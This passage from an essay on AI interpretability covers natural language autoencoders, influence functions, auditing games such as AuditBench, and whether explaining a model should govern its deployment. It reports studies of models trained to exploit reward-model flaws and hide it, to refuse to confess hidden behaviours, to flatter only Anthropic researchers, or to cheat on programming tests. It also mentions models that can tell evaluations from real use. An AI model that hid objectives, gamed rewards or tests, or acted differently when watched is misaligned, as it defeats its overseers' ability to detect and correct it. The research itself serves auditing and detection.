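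The practical benefit is small for an outside analyst. A company that keeps its system prompt secret has the same reason to withhold the activations, because anyone with the weights could recover the prompt from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored activations like the text that produced them.

### What the account leaves out

The argument for yes assumes that we only want to explain the run that happened. An account of a refusal might trace it to a sentence in the system prompt. To say whether the model would have complied without that sentence, the analyst must run the model again or understand the weights well enough to predict the result. Defenders can reply that a complete account includes the weights, which determine the probabilities for every context. This is a good answer if the analyst already knows which context to ask about.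 Otherwise she has to search an enormous number of possible contexts for the relevant one, and an account of a single run may not help.

Another objection is that even if training acts only through the weights, a full description of the weights doesn't identify the data behind them. For example, a model with one weight, trained to minimise that weight's average squared distance from the training examples, learns their mean. The examples 1 and 3 give a weight of 2, and so do the examples 2 and 2, so nobody could tell from the weight which pair the developer used. Defenders can reply that the difference has no effect on the output once training has ended. Knowing the weight is therefore enough to predict the model's output, but a developer who wants to remove faulty data before training the next model also needs to know which examples were used.

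If a filter in the deployment layer rewrote the reply, part of the cause lies outside the network, and explaining the network's probabilities would not fully explain the reply. Defenders of the assumption that these probabilities are the thing to explain have to concede this or extend the account to the surrounding software. That extension would cover program code and logs, which no one needs interpretability to understand.

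### Error and context in four combinations

An SAE's error and an analyst's knowledge of the context can be combined in four ways.

| | Context known | Context unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Low SAE error | An operator replays a fully logged chat on a subject that was common in the SAE's training text | An analyst replays the same chat without the system prompt that made the model refuse |
| High SAE error | A company has kept every prompt and document full of product codes, but its SAE has no latent for the codes | An outside researcher receives a few activations from that deployment, with no prompts or documents |

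If the company sends the outside researcher its prompts and documents, she learns the context, but the SAE's error on the activations she already has doesn't change. A better SAE would reduce that error, but the analyst who replayed the chat without its system prompt still wouldn't have the prompt, and would only get a more accurate description of the wrong run.

Complete logs of prompts and training would not make the error readable either. With the logs and the weights, a researcher could reproduce each activation and compute its error vector almost exactly, but the result would still be thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. The logs could help indirectly by showing her that she should train a dictionary on product codes. Similarly, a latent for product codes could give an analyst a hint about documents she never saw. But neither quantity can be calculated from the other.

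### Turning activations into text

Some recent methods try to describe the content of an activation in English. If they worked perfectly, they might both recover missing context and make the unexplained variance readable. Anthropic's version is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. A second, the reconstructor, turns this description back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original.

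The NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance, which corresponds to an FVU of 20–40%. They recovered only part of the context. Some descriptions quoted sentences from the input, but a description has fewer than 500 tokens and cannot reproduce a long prompt in full. Others included invented details, such as a description of a text about Korean historical records that named a source the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details.

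As training continued, the NLAs explained more variance and did better on five tests of whether their descriptions contained expected information. But the rate of false claims about the context stayed roughly flat, so in this case lower reconstruction error did not make the descriptions more accurate about the context.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the training objective, which requires only that a description let the reconstructor identify the activation. A description can do that and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a similar prediction on 40 conversations, using a model that scored a true description against eight alternatives. The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations,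 but only 56–64% of those against fluent descriptions of the same activation with one, two or four false claims (chance is 50%).

NLAs can also reveal some effects of the context. For the rhyming couplet from the earlier work on planning, the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited it to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions capture the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction, so the result shows a causal connection but doesn't show that the state is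 a belief.

Other verbalizers may add knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method answered 64% correctly from activations. The same model also answered 64% correctly from the input text alone, so the activations gave no overall advantage on these questions.

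They then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. Verbalizers that had not seen the biographies got every question about these people wrong. When the researchers instead trained the verbalizer, but not the target model, on the biographies, the verbalizer gave the invented attributes in 12–50% of cases. These experiments used small models and did not include NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, which reduces the difference in what the two models have learned, but it could still draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.

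An NLA also reads one token position at a time, usually at a single layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models trained to hide a secret word. For several of these models, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. A new version that reads 28 layers at once was more sensitive in these cases. The activations at one layer may completely determine the output and still be hard to read.

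### Tracing a behaviour to its data

A model's internals can suggest what to look for in its training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of the activations mentioned that language long before the reply began, often before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. To check this, they had to search the training data, where they found such examples.

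Training-data attribution is a more systematic way to connect behaviour to data. It estimates how much a behaviour would change if the developer had left out a given example. The most reliable way to find out is to train the model again without the example, which is far too expensive to do for every one. Influence functions approximate the result. If training minimises the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes a measured behaviour $f$ by about

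$$\frac1n\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top K^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The formula gives a large value when the push that $z$ gave to the weights strongly affects the behaviour. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that removing $z$ moves the weights only slightly, and neither assumption holds exactly for a large network.

The formula also needs the example $z$ itself. In the one-weight model, the examples 1 and 3 give the same weight, 2, as two examples of 2. Leaving out the 3 changes the weight to 1, while leaving out one of the 2s changes nothing, so the attribution depends on the data as well as the weight. Attribution needs the examples, so it can rank those in a developer's archive but can't recover any that nobody kept. The developer may also get little warning from it when thousands of examples each contribute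 a small amount.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example in 2025. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model with an exploitable reward model (a model that scores replies during training) and compared how well different auditing techniques helped diagnose the result. They trained the target model on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 flaws of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

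Four teams then investigated the model with different access to its data and internals. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to separate the contribution of the internals from that of the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on access to the training data.

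AI agents also investigated the same model. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Some NLA descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. Investigators can therefore sometimes identify the data that shaped a model from its weights. This probably worked here because the model was trained on explicit descriptions of its own flaws. A student model that acquired a preference for cats from number sequences would not have been trained on such descriptions.

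This success also depended on choices that an auditor of an unknown model might not know to make. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned individual biases.

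Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the training data. Those with all the data mostly searched the post-training data, apparently because they assumed the problem came from post-training, but the decisive documents were in the pretraining text.

AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent chats with a model, usually with the help of one additional tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which use a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 51.6–58.0%.

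Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on average, but on one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised success from 1 to 8 of 16 runs. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 runs when it used a tool that let it write the start of the model's replies, with varied prompts from a second model.

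One of the behaviours shows why the choice of context matters. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use internals helped the agent find this behaviour. Most of them read activations from 50 generic prompts, in which the behaviour probably never appeared. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could make the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The weights did contain information about the missing context, but it took a new kind of prompt to reveal it.

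The benchmark may underestimate tools that use internals, because the agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. However, the tools may look better here than they would on models with more diffuse problems, because the models tested are narrow fine-tunes.

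### Explaining a system and authorising its use

Even a perfect explanation of a model would not settle whether a hospital or a bank should use it. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence about internals is relevant to this decision, but they consider it a fallacy to make it the decisive condition. They argue that such evidence is unnecessary when people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or is accountable for its mistakes.

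One of their reasons is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks, so permission should apply to a particular use, not to a model in general. In one experiment, AI helped consultants on many tasks, but on a complex one it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Their other reason is that societies already authorise experts without understanding how their brains work. A surgeon, for example, must pass exams, practise under supervision and build a record of results, and she can lose her licence.

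They propose six requirements for each deployment $d$: a defined domain, checkable outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each $v_i(d)$ is 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if not, and the overall result is

$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d).$$

A single zero blocks authorisation, however good the rest is.

The claim that internal evidence is insufficient is hard to dispute. Two companies can run the same model with different system prompts, filters and appeal procedures. A complete account of the model's weights would be identical for both, so it couldn't show which company runs the model responsibly.

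The claim that internal evidence is unnecessary is weaker, because it depends on the output checks covering the contexts that matter. The model with the hidden favouritism would have passed a check that never included an Anthropic researcher. Konrad and colleagues also cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use (AUROC 0.83), which makes the comparison with a surgeon's exams less reassuring. They concede that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, and that deceptive objectives may be such a case. But none of their six requirements mentions internal evidence, so a deployment could meet all six without anyone looking inside the model, unless the evaluator decides that its outputs can't really be checked otherwise.

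They also rely on a result from Basu and colleagues, who found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a clinical model's internals indicated a hazard and how well its outputs did. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding a model doesn't mean one can correct it. A regulator, however, may only need to decide whether to allow the model. If the model's internals indicate a hazard that its answers omit, she has a good reason to refuse, even if nobody knows how to fix it. But an inspection that finds nothing wrong is weak grounds for approval, because most tools miss most hidden behaviours.

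The alternative Konrad and colleagues prefer is also far from complete in practice. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 of which had a prospective study to monitor them after release. Regulators would have less chance of noticing if a new context changed how the other 630 behaved.
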